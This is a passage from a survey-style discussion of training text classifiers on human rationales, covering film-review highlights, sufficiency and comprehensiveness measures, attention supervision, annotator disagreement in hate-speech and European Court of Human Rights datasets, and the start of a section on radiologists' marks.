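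$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i - w\cdot v_{ij}) \;\ge\; \mu\,(1-\xi_{ij})$$

Here *x* records which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks review *i* contains, *v* does the same for the copy without highlight *j*, and *w* is the list of weights. The label *y* is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and μ sets how much the classifier's confidence should fall when the highlight is removed. The term ξ lets training break the rule, with a penalty, when a highlight is poor.

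Suppose the highlight is "the romance was enchanting". "The" and "was" almost certainly occur elsewhere in the review, so deleting the highlight removes only "romance" and "enchanting" from the list of words. The rule then requires the weights of those two words to sum to a sufficiently positive number. Highlighting a few unnecessary common words therefore does little harm.

Adding highlights to all 1,600 training reviews raised accuracy on 200 other reviews from the same collection from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the training reviews raised it to 91.7%. Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on parts of the reviews. Accuracy fell when they deleted the highlighted text from the training reviews, so the highlights contained much of the useful evidence. It fell further when they kept only the highlighted text, so the rest of the text was useful too.

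Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators and more than quadrupled it for the other. Sullivan and colleagues found that highlighting took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. At double the time, labelling and highlighting 800 reviews takes about as long as labelling 1,600. The 800 highlighted reviews gave 89.3% accuracy and the 1,600 labelled ones 88.5%, so highlighting was only a slightly better use of time than labelling more reviews.

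Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, took the highlights less literally, as clues to the right weights for the classifier. They modelled how an annotator who knew those weights would choose what to highlight. The 2007 paper had suggested that such a model should allow for annotators' sloppiness, bias and limited patience.

### Random sentences and automatic highlights

Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, repeated the film-review experiment with substitutes for the human highlights. One was a random quarter of the sentences in each review. The others were the sentences whose sentiment matched the review's label, as judged with either a list of about 8,000 positive, negative and neutral words or OpinionFinder, a program trained on news articles. The researchers also tested the substitutes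 on four kinds of product review, which had no human highlights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Highlights | Film reviews | Product reviews, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 82.7 |
| Random sentences | 90.0 | 84.1 |
| Word list | 91.4 | 84.5 |
| OpinionFinder | 91.8 | 84.1 |
| Human | 91.6 | – |
| Human and OpinionFinder | 92.5 | – |

On film reviews, random sentences produced almost half of the gain, but the human highlights did significantly better. So the content of the highlights mattered, unlike that of the human attention maps in HINT and SCR. But a word list did about as well, so the annotators had mostly supplied knowledge already available elsewhere about which words express praise or criticism.

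Random sentences worked as well as the other substitutes on product reviews. Yessenalina and colleagues point out that about 78% of sentences in product reviews express an opinion, compared with about 25% in film reviews, so almost any sentence is a reasonable highlight. Human highlights can add little when most of the text is evidence.

A correct highlight can teach a model something false. In one positive review, an annotator marked "impossible to hate". A classifier that only adds up the weights of single words can't represent the way "impossible" reverses "hate", so the deletion rule pushes it towards counting one or both words as positive.

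### Do the highlights contain enough?

Models that take account of word order do not have this limitation, but they may need words that people leave unmarked. Two measures test for this, one using the highlights alone and the other using everything else:

$$\text{Suff} = 1-\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid r)\big)$$

$$\text{Comp} = \max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x\setminus r)\big)$$

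Here *p* is the probability the model gives to ŷ, its prediction for the full text *x*. Sufficiency is high if the probability stays nearly the same when the model is given only the highlights *r*. Comprehensiveness is high if the probability falls sharply when the highlights are removed. For example, a model might give "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the whole review, 0.70 for the highlights and 0.55 for the rest. Sufficiency would be 0.75 and comprehensiveness 0.40.

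DeYoung and colleagues proposed the two measures for testing a model's explanations. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied them to human rationales from six datasets, and the rationales often scored poorly. Sufficiency was generally lower for RoBERTa, a transformer and the most accurate of the four models tested, than for the simpler models, and on five of the six datasets RoBERTa depended more on unmarked text than logistic regression or a random forest did. Its comprehensiveness scores were between 0.3 and 0.5, so it often remained fairly confident in its predictions without the highlighted words.

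Some of these low scores were due to the annotators. One highlight, meant to support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, included the release date but not the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. In an abusive comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one. Comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the model could still classify the comment as abusive from the other insult. In other cases the problem was the model. An annotator marked "sits" and "laying" as the reason two descriptions of a man contradict each other. Those words are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but their sufficiency was only 0.002.

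A model's default answer can also distort the scores. If a model labels comments harmless unless it detects an insult, an empty highlight looks almost perfectly sufficient for a harmless comment. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the score for a blank text, and found that highlights in harmless comments were barely more informative than no text at all. Even with this correction, part of a low sufficiency score may reflect how little a few isolated words resemble the model's training data, rather than missing evidence.

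Failing to highlight some relevant words is less of a problem for Zaidan and colleagues' method, which still trains the classifier on the full review and only trains it to be less confident when a highlighted passage is removed. An explanation loss requires more complete highlighting because it also penalizes the model for using unmarked words.

### A loss the model can satisfy in one layer

Ferreira and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier whose top-layer attention came to resemble human rationales. Most other attributions hardly changed, including one from DecompX, a method that follows each word's contribution through the whole network. This shows how a model can satisfy an explanation loss while still using words that people did not mark.

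A transformer processes text in layers, and in each layer every word's position takes in information from other positions. By the top layer, the position of "masterpiece" may carry information from the whole sentence. The classifier could therefore move its top-layer attention to the highlighted positions and still use information that those positions had taken in from unmarked words in lower layers. When Ferreira and colleagues checked each layer separately, plausibility had risen only in the top layer.

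They then tried attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers and is much harder to satisfy in this way. In ordinary training, the plausibility of rollout hardly moved, from 27.9 to 28.7 out of 100, although a model trained on nothing but the explanation loss reached 89.4. Apparently the classifier could not lower this loss much without becoming worse at its main task. To force the issue, they replaced the weighted sum of the two losses with a strict limit:

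$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

They set *b* close to the lowest achievable explanation loss, so the model had to match the rationales first and then classify as well as it could. The training sentences came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains snippets from film reviews. The table shows F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both classes equally, for further SST sentences and as an average over four other collections: Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews, IMDb, Yelp and Amazon.

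| Training | SST | Other collections | Plausibility by DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |
| Top-layer attention, ordinary | 94.3 | 91.0 | 58.4 |
| Rollout, ordinary | 94.1 | 90.9 | 58.6 |
| Top-layer attention, forced | 94.5 | 89.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout, forced | 91.1 | 88.1 | 76.9 |
| Gradients, forced | 91.6 | 82.0 | 61.3 |

Ordinary training on top-layer attention raised the average on other collections by 0.9 points. The largest gain, from 91.0 to 93.1, was on Zaidan and colleagues' reviews, but without rationales the scores there had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across 15 runs. Much of the improvement came from fewer very poor runs. By a rough calculation, only the 0.7-point gain on Yelp is more than twice its standard error.

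Ferreira and colleagues doubt that greater reliance on the highlighted words caused the gain, because DecompX showed no such increase. They did not train on random words, so the gain may not depend on which words are highlighted. When they forced the classifier to rely on the highlighted words throughout the network, it became less accurate on both familiar and new data. This drop would make sense if the other words contain useful evidence, as they did in 2007.

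For this experiment, people had rated the sentiment of every phrase in a sentence, and a rule selected as rationales the phrases with stronger ratings than any of their parts. Asking people to highlight their reasons might have produced different targets, but the rule avoids omissions by annotators who get bored and stop marking.

### Six datasets and four models

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether such gains generalize. They trained four small language models on 14 versions of tasks from six datasets, three times each, with and without a loss on top-layer attention. The table gives the F1 score with rationales divided by the score without them, so 1.00 means no change.

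| Task | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments, familiar topics | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Finding arguments, new topics | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Hate speech, words anyone marked | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Hate speech, words everyone marked | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Inference between sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

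In the other eight versions, where the models had to detect a type of phrase or name, the ratios ranged from 0.95 to 1.05. Each model improved on six to eight of the 14 versions. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above 1 in only about ten of the 56 combinations of model and task, and entirely below 1 in six. Kamp and colleagues advise caution about these intervals because each is based on three runs.

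The best result for out-of-distribution accuracy is BERT's at recognising arguments on new topics, where its F1 score rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to its score on familiar topics. The same rationales lowered the average scores of the other three models. ModernBERT had a larger gain on hate speech, 22%, but it started from only 0.50 and reached about 0.61, still below BERT's 0.66 without rationales.

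These results measure the value of human highlights only indirectly. Annotators highlighted reasons for a label in only two of the six datasets, hate speech and inference. The other four reuse existing annotations. If the task is to say whether a sentence mentions a person, for example, the "rationale" is the person's name. The loss also applied only to the top layer, so the models could have satisfied it in the way Ferreira and colleagues describe.

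Across the six datasets, Kamp and colleagues found no clear relation between how informative the rationales were and how much training on them helped. They had expected the most informative rationales to help most. They measured informativeness by how far the probability of the correct label fell when a model was given only the rationale, so a score near zero means the rationale is enough by itself. The correlation for BERT was −0.49, in the expected direction, but with six data points it was far from significant (*p* = 0.33). For the other models it was weak or absent.

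For individual texts, the models tended to be right more often when the rationale alone was *not* enough. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure reflects the surrounding text more than the quality of the rationale. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because if removing the context lowers the probability of the correct label by more than 0.5, that probability must have started above 0.5, so the model's answer was right. The measure is therefore a poor guide to which highlights are worth collecting.

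### Pooling disputed highlights

The two hate-speech rows in the table differ only in how Kamp and colleagues combined several annotators' marks. In one version, a word was part of the rationale if any annotator had marked it, and in the other, only if all of them had. The first version was closer to sufficient for all four models, as expected since it contains more words, and the gains from training on it were mostly larger. Kamp and colleagues conclude that words annotators disagree on are worth keeping.

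But the two versions contain the same posts with the same labels, so models trained without rationales should score about the same on both. ModernBERT scored 0.499 on the pooled version and 0.547 on the unanimous one, and Pythia scored 0.582 and 0.621. Multiplying these scores by the ratios in the table gives ModernBERT about 0.61 with the pooled marks and 0.62 with the unanimous ones, and Pythia about 0.62 and 0.64. The apparent advantage of pooling comes largely from its lower starting scores. Keeping disputed words may still be sensible, since dropping them discards the minority's reasons, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes a model more accurate.

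### Inference between sentences

In inference tasks, a model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. Kamp and colleagues found no benefit from rationales on these tasks, but they cite a 2022 study by Stacey, Belinkov and Rei that reported improvements on both familiar and new kinds of text. They also cite a 2022 study by Carton, Kanoria and Tan that improved accuracy on three tasks by 0.4% to 3%. So careful training on rationales can help, even if the effect is small and hard to reproduce with a simple loss function.

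Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, trained one network to select words and another to answer from the selected words. With human highlights as targets for the selection, token F1 between the selected and highlighted words rose from 0.25 to 0.79. The selected words also became more sufficient and more comprehensive, so this was not simply a change in appearance. Yet accuracy went from 90.5% to 90.3% on familiar data, from 74.7% to 74.1% on a broader collection of texts, and from 67.1% to 66.1% on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. (The training also rewarded faithfulness directly, so the highlights cannot take all the credit or blame.)

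The annotation rules may be partly responsible. In e-SNLI, the dataset behind these highlights, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence if the pair was neutral. If the second sentence followed from the first, they had to mark at least one word in the first. The location of the marks therefore partly reveals the answer, and a model that learns where they fall is partly learning the rules. Chiang and Lee note that annotators also had to write an explanation using the words they had highlighted, which may have led them to choose words that were easy to put in a sentence.

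Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, trained the attention of a recurrent network, an older kind of model, on three sets of human highlights. The attention became more plausible on all three. Accuracy held up on restaurant reviews and hate speech but fell on e-SNLI, and they attribute the drop to the annotation instructions. A penalty that concentrated attention on fewer words, without using human highlights, also made the attention more plausible.

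### Explanations that people prefer

Highlights might be worth collecting for the explanations they produce, even if they don't improve accuracy. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained two otherwise similar networks on the 2007 film reviews. One used human highlights to learn how much weight to give each sentence, and the other used only the labels. Crowd workers then saw the three sentences each network had weighted most heavily and chose the set that better supported the verdict.

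For 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly, workers preferred the sentences chosen by the highlight-trained network 43% of the time, preferred the other network's 20% of the time, and judged the two equal 36% of the time. The other network tended to choose sentences about the plot. Each network uses its sentence weights directly in its decision, so the chosen sentences affected the classification. The highlight-trained network was also more accurate, at 90.0% against 88.5%, but that is a difference of only three of the 200 test reviews, and Strout and colleagues had picked the best of several runs.

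Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both networks got wrong. The network trained on human highlights tended to choose sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the other more often chose sentences that pointed to the right one. They caution that they had too few cases to be sure. If the pattern holds, training on highlights gives people better reasons to accept a correct answer but fewer signs that an answer is wrong.

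## Hate speech and human rights cases: when annotators have different reasons

Whether a post is hateful or a government has violated someone's rights is partly a matter of judgment, so two careful annotators can mark different evidence without either being wrong. Most of the earlier tasks have a correct answer, so it was reasonable to suspect that annotators who marked different evidence there had missed something.

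Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, give a mild example from a test of common sense. Three annotators may all answer "bus depot" to the question "Where would you find people standing in a line outside?" One might mark "people standing" as the reason, another "a line outside", and the third both phrases. The first two reasons don't overlap, like the maps of the cat's face and tail. A majority vote keeps both phrases, though only the third annotator marked both.

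Annotators may disagree like this because someone made a slip, the instructions left something open, the text contains more than one sufficient reason, or they see the matter differently. Averaging is the right remedy only for slips, and a coefficient of agreement doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement.

One way to tell mistakes from real disagreement is to show annotators each other's reasons. For VariErrNLI, a dataset that Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) describe in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, four people did the same inference task as in e-SNLI and wrote a sentence explaining each label. The same four then judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. A label is probably a mistake if the person who chose it later rejects their own explanation, and a disagreement is probably real if people who chose another label accept the explanation. The evidence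 is less direct for hate speech and legal cases.

### Three workers or two experts

The main English dataset, from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and another social network, Gab. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. The researchers left 919 posts out of their analysis because the workers chose three different labels. If the majority label was hate speech or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted words that could justify it, about 5.5 out of 23 on average.

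A worker who considered a post merely offensive might therefore have had to justify calling it hate speech. The people who highlighted a post also hadn't always labelled it. So a highlight in HateXplain doesn't necessarily show why anyone held a particular view.

HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts labeled each comment as either offensive or not offensive. The table shows the annotator agreement that Muscato and colleagues report for both datasets.

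| | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per text | 3 workers | 2 experts |
| Agreement on labels (alpha) | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on highlights (alpha) | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Average overlap of highlights | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Mathew and colleagues had reported a slightly higher alpha of 0.46 for the HateXplain labels. By either figure, the workers agreed at least as well on the words as on the label. This doesn't show that people with different opinions share their reasons, because the workers highlighted only posts that a majority had already found hateful or offensive, and they were all justifying the same label.

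The choice of posts also made agreement easier. Mathew and colleagues found posts by searching for words on lists of hateful and offensive terms, so many contain an obvious slur. The three words that workers highlighted most often in hateful posts appear in 30% of those posts, and the three they highlighted most often in offensive posts appear in 47% of those. Agreement would probably be lower on posts that imply contempt without using a slur.

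The Brazilian experts agreed with each other more on both labels and highlights. Their expertise may be one reason, but they also had fewer labels to choose from and a narrower subject.

Comparisons with other tasks need similar care. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) lists an alpha of 0.84 for sentiment in short film-review snippets, 0.64 for ungrammatical sentences and 0.46 for HateXplain, which makes hate speech look by far the most disputed. The first two figures come from people marking important words, but the third is identical to the figure Mathew and colleagues reported for agreement on labels.

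### What training on the highlights changed

Mathew and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer, with and without an explanation loss, which trains the model's top-layer attention to match the annotators' highlights. The highlights raised accuracy only from 69.0% to 69.8%. They seemed to do more to reduce a known bias, in which models treat a harmless post as toxic because it mentions a group that often receives abuse. A score for separating toxic from harmless posts about the same group, combined over ten groups, rose from 0.762 to 0.807. But the model's attention matched the highlights less closely, with token F1 falling from 0.497 to 0.411.

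A later method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), brought the model's attention much closer to the human highlights. When Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, raised the strength of the explanation loss from zero to 100, the overlap score rose from 0.019 to 0.572. This score counts how often the model's words overlap with the human ones by more than half. Classification performance hardly changed at any strength. On the Portuguese comments, F1 was 0.903 without highlights and peaked at 0.921 with a weak loss.

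As in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, the model probably satisfied the loss in one place, since SRA supervises only one of BERT's 144 attention heads. When Eilertsen and colleagues removed the words that SRA's attention picked out, the probability of the predicted label fell by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for ordinary BERT. So the more human-like highlights were no better at showing which words the model relied on. The score for posts about the same group stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 at every supervision strength, including zero, so the earlier improvement in bias did not reappear.

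Eilertsen and colleagues also faced the problem of telling errors from opinions. While studying the model's predictions, they identified 335 test posts whose labels looked wrong to them, though they acknowledge that some of these labels may reflect legitimate disagreement. Leaving these posts out raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. With only about 2,000 posts in the test set, these figures imply that the model had got roughly nine in ten of the excluded posts wrong. Excluding them would raise accuracy whether or not the labels were mistaken.

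### Four ways to combine highlights

Muscato and colleagues reproduce a HateXplain post that attacks supporters of illegal immigration as "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators labelled it hate speech and one labelled it offensive. The table shows which words they marked.

| Words | Marked by | Majority target | Pooled target | Graded target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
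| illegal, liberal | Two | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| idiot, culture, refugees | One | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The two annotators who chose "hate speech" marked almost the same words, with an overlap of 5/6. Their overlaps with the third annotator were only 5/9 and 4/9. Only the third annotator marked "idiot", the plainest insult in the post, so the majority target leaves it out. The word is a good reason to call the post offensive but a weaker reason to call it hate speech. The different highlights here may well reflect different views, though it's unclear whether the third annotator was marking words to support their own opinion or the majority's label.

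Muscato and colleagues trained SRA on each kind of target, and on a fourth they call random. For the graded version, they also replaced the majority label with the distribution of annotators' votes. The table gives accuracy and the overlap score for the majority highlights, the other two single-label versions, and the more accurate kind of graded training in Portuguese.

| Target | English accuracy | English overlap score | Portuguese accuracy | Portuguese overlap score |
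|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.904 | 0.716 |
| Pooled | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.897 | 0.321 |
| Random | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.904 | 0.373 |
| Graded | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.909 | 0.429 |

The random row seems to show a familiar result, that meaningless marks work about as well as human ones, but this reading depends on how the random marks were chosen. Muscato and colleagues describe them only as "tokens randomly sampled", and they don't specify in their appendix how many words they sampled or from which part of the post.

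If they had sampled from the whole post, a model could not have learned where the chosen words would be, and its attention should have matched people about as badly as SRA's did without any highlights (an overlap score of 0.019). The score of 0.557 makes it more likely that they sampled from the words annotators had marked. They also present the random version alongside the pooled one as a way to capture variation between annotators, and the two have fairly similar overlap scores in each language. If they did sample from the marked words, the random target contains only some of the human highlights, so it can't serve as a control annotation.

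The overlap score may also understate the difference, because it only records whether a match passes 50%. On a measure of how well the model ranks marked words above unmarked ones, the random version scored 0.681 in English and 0.694 in Portuguese, while the majority version scored 0.753 and 0.831.

Thinning might also explain the lower English accuracy, because the same insult could be a target in one post and not in the next, which would make the training inconsistent. But accuracy in Portuguese did not fall, and the English baseline may not be comparable. Its figures match those published by Eilertsen and colleagues to the third decimal, so they appear to be averages of five runs with the original code. Muscato and colleagues ran their own versions with one fixed random seed, and every English version in the table scored below that baseline. Accuracy varied by only about 0.007 between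 the original runs, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a drop of 0.037, but a difference in the code could explain part of it.

Pooling did not raise accuracy in either language, so these results don't support Kamp and colleagues' case for it. Graded targets should be best at reproducing the spread of annotators' opinions. In English, the distance between the model's label probabilities and the annotators' votes fell from 0.180 with majority targets to 0.120 with graded ones. But it also fell to 0.131 with the random highlights and a single majority label, so most of the improvement didn't require grading. In Portuguese, only the graded versions lowered the distance, from 0.061 to about 0.048. The graded versions changed both the labels and the highlights, so the improvement may come from the labels rather than the highlights.

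People also disagree about how good a model's highlights are. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate the graded model's highlights for 40 posts. One post joked that girls were joining the Boy Scouts to bring the boys sandwiches. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how much sense the highlighted words made, the five people gave two 4s, a 3, a 2 and a 1.

### Whose reasons do models match?

If disagreement is more than noise, it might vary with people's backgrounds. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues looked for this in two collections of reviews and one of common-sense questions, which are much less contentious than hate speech. They analysed marks from 744 annotators in six groups: Black or African American, Latino or Hispanic, and White or Caucasian people, each split into under 36 and over 37. Unlike the workers in HateXplain, these annotators chose their own label and then marked evidence for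 it. The researchers compared highlights only where all six groups had given the same answer, which left 152 to 209 texts in each collection.

White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to everyone else's. Young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar in both collections of reviews, but not in the common-sense questions. The researchers then computed attributions for 16 transformers. In the reviews, the models tended to match white annotators best. They also matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except in film reviews, where they matched young white annotators better than older white ones. Averaged over the models, token F1 was 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054.

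That gap may reflect how many words each group marked rather than different reasoning. For each group, the researchers had the model select the same share of words that the group's members marked on average. If a person and a model each pick 30% of the words at random, their token F1 is about 0.30, and it rises if both pick more. Older Black annotators marked 32.1% of the words in film reviews and younger ones 25.1%, which by itself could produce a gap of about 0.07. In all six comparisons of older and younger annotators on reviews, including the exception, the models better matched the group that had marked more words. The average of 0.29 is also close to what random selection would give, so the models did not match anyone's reasons very well.

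The groups may really differ in how much text they mark, but the difference may also be due to who happened to take part. Only one member of each group marked each text, and each group had between 26 and 50 annotators per collection. Comparing the groups after equalising the number of marked words would show whether they choose different words or just more of them.

The ethnic categories are uncertain as well. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found many people whose stated ethnicity didn't match the one on file with the recruitment platform. In particular, many people listed as Latino or Hispanic identified themselves as white. The researchers point out that these mismatches aren't necessarily errors, since people often identify with more than one group. They still replaced these participants, which probably made the groups more distinct than they are in the population. They also stress that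 they could study only a few of the many possible ethnic identities.

Larger models were usually more accurate but matched the highlights less well, much as the most accurate image networks matched human clicks less well.

### Two lawyers and the same facts

Experts might agree better than members of the public, particularly in a field with written rules. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023) tested this with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears allegations that a state has violated particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its dataset, RAVE, contains highlights by two specialists in human rights law. One had been a case lawyer at the court, and the other was a visiting law professor who had trained there.

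The lawyers read the facts of 40 cases, which averaged 2,764 words per case. For each article that an applicant had invoked (76 across all the cases), they predicted whether the court had found a violation and marked the facts that made either outcome more likely. One lawyer marked an average of 485 words per article, and the other marked 373.

Their mean kappa was 0.24, ranging from −0.03 to 0.56. Kappa exceeded 0.4 for only 13 of the 76 articles. In a case of average length, a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to about 700 words marked by at least one lawyer, of which both marked roughly 150. Agreement was this low even though they had worked on the guidelines together and practised on ten other cases.

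Xu and colleagues classify the possible causes of disagreement as follows:

- **Ambiguity:** the law supports more than one interpretation.
- **Unclear narrative:** the court's staff wrote the facts in a confusing or repetitive way.
- **Missing context:** the task doesn't specify exactly what the applicant alleged.
- **Noise:** an annotator is careless, or the software gets in the way.
- **Subjectivity:** annotators differ in their opinions, training or knowledge of the case.
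- **Change over time:** an annotator's view or the case law shifts.

They then looked for measurable signs of some of these causes and compared the lawyers' agreement with and without each sign.

| Possible cause | Sign | Mean kappa without it | Mean kappa with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The judges were divided | 0.218 | 0.344 |
| Ambiguity | The court lists it as a key case | 0.242 | 0.249 |
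| Missing context | The court's database omits the allegation | 0.278 | 0.086 |
| Missing context | The allegation concerns Article 6 | 0.260 | 0.150 |

Missing context is the best-supported explanation for the lawyers' disagreement. The allegations the database omits are mostly subsidiary, and the lawyers explained that whether an allegation was primary or subsidiary affected how they read the case. Article 6, on fair trials, has many parts, and the lawyers didn't know which one the applicant meant. They also agreed somewhat less on cases with more paragraphs (*r* = −0.27).

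However, agreement among the lawyers reached only 0.278 even when the database had listed the allegation, so fixing that omission would leave most of the disagreement. The results for ambiguity don't help explain it, because the lawyers agreed more on cases that had divided the judges. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law has since become settled. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

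The results for subjectivity are hard to interpret because the finding Xu and colleagues report conflicts with their description of the coding. They report, surprisingly, that the lawyers' highlights agreed more when the lawyers predicted different outcomes (a kappa of 0.341) than when they predicted the same one (0.225). According to the coding description, the higher figure belongs to cases where they predicted the same outcome, which would not be surprising. If the reported finding is right, the two lawyers often picked out the same facts and drew opposite conclusions from them, and highlights would miss the part of their reasoning on which they differed.

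Some of the disagreement may come from how the lawyers marked repeated facts rather than how they understood the law. Under the guidelines, they had to mark a repeated fact only once, unless the repetition itself mattered. If one lawyer marks the first of several orders extending someone's detention and the other marks the third, the kappa falls even though they have given the same reason. Counting shared facts rather than shared words would avoid this, just as counting whole objects does in the example of the cat's face and tail.

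Six trained models agreed with the lawyers' highlights even less, with average kappas between 0.09 and 0.12. Giving the models the text of the relevant article raised their F1 for predicting outcomes from about 66% to 74% but did not noticeably change which words they relied on.

### Asking an expert what to ignore

A year earlier, largely the same group had used a lawyer's knowledge in a different way. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that models relied on shortcuts created by how the court writes its documents. One widely used dataset counts cases that the court refused to consider as "no violation". The texts of these cases nearly always open with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation, which the other texts lack. Adding the word "represented"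 to a case with a violation could change a model's prediction. The paragraph numbers also differed between the two kinds of case. When the researchers deleted the numbers from the test data, the F1 score of a model trained with them fell by nearly 30 points, to 51.2%.

To find more of these signals, they had a simple program list the words that best predicted the outcome, and a lawyer picked out the legally irrelevant ones. They then trained the model to discard this information, along with the length of the text and the country involved:

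$$\min_{F,\,C}\;\Big[L\big(C(F(x)),\,y\big)-\sum_k \lambda_k\,L\big(D_k(F(x)),\,y_k\big)\Big]$$

*F* is the part of the network that turns the case *x* into an internal summary, and *C* predicts the outcome *y* from that summary. Each *D* is trained to predict a distracting feature *yₖ*, such as the country, from the same summary, while *F* is trained to make *D* fail. The lawyer's list specifies what to ignore, as *A* does in Ross and colleagues' penalty, but one list covers every case, so nobody has to mark thousands of documents.

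The table shows how well the models then matched a lawyer's choice of relevant paragraphs. If the lawyer marked ten paragraphs in a case, the score is the percentage of the model's ten most influential paragraphs that the lawyer had also marked.

| Prediction | Random choice | Ordinary training | Shortcuts removed | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 | 81.2, 81.5 |
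| Articles alleged | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 | 78.1, 77.5 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 69.3, 68.3 |
| Articles violated, given those alleged | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 77.4, 78.7 |

Removing the shortcuts improved the models' agreement with the lawyer by 3.5 to 5.9 points on every task, but agreement was still poor, only six to nine points better than random choice. Each test used 25 to 50 cases, with standard errors of around three points. The gain over models that had lost only the paragraph numbers was statistically significant in the main tests for three of the four tasks.

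The F1 scores hardly changed, which is expected when the test cases contain most of the same shortcuts. The 30-point drop is better evidence that removing a shortcut is worthwhile.

Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues noted that agreement among several experts would set an upper limit for such models, and that nobody had measured this agreement. Based on RAVE, the limit may be quite low.

### One standard or several

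Researchers can try to reduce this disagreement. Xu and colleagues recommend better guidelines and more precise information about each allegation, and the differences in their table suggest that this would help. Reducing disagreement also suits tasks with an official answer, such as predicting a court's decision. But Xu and colleagues warn that instructions covering every writing style and pattern of facts would be very expensive. Stricter rules also make annotators agree whether or not the rules are right. If hate speech annotators were told to mark only slurs, their agreement would be excellent, but a model trained on their marks would learn little about posts without slurs.

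The alternative is to keep each annotator's view. Graded highlights only partly do this, because they record how many people marked each word but not which words the same person marked. If half the annotators mark "people standing" and the other half mark "a line outside", every word in both phrases gets 0.5. The scores would be the same if half had marked both phrases and half had marked neither.

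Sarumi and colleagues keep each annotator's views separate. They train a model on the labels and written explanations in VariErrNLI and tell it which of the four annotators to imitate, along with that person's age, gender, nationality and education. The model then predicts the annotator's label and writes an explanation in that person's style. They report that adding explanations raised F1 on the labels from 70.5% for an earlier model to 92.3% with one design and 93.9% with another.

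The explanations can't account for all of this gain. In the first design, the part that writes explanations works separately from the part that predicts labels, so it can't make the predictions more accurate. Something else must have changed, perhaps the training settings or the scoring. The dataset is also too small to link annotators' reasons to their backgrounds, because three of the four annotators were Chinese master's students in their twenties and the fourth was a German postdoctoral researcher.

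A direct test for highlighted words would be to swap them between annotators. One model would learn to predict a person's labels using that person's own highlights, and another would learn to predict the same labels using a colleague's highlights for the same posts. If both did equally well, there would be little reason to keep each annotator's highlights separate.

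## Medical images: what experts mark and what they leave out

Radiologists should agree more easily than the two human rights lawyers did, because an enlarged heart has a definite place in an X-ray and radiologists train for years to find such abnormalities. If experts' marks are better training targets than crowd workers' marks, the advantage should be visible in medical images.

### How far radiologists agree on a location

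Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had two radiologists draw reference outlines of findings on 668 chest X-rays and three others draw a second set for the same findings. Both groups knew in advance which of ten findings each X-ray contained, so they only had to locate them.

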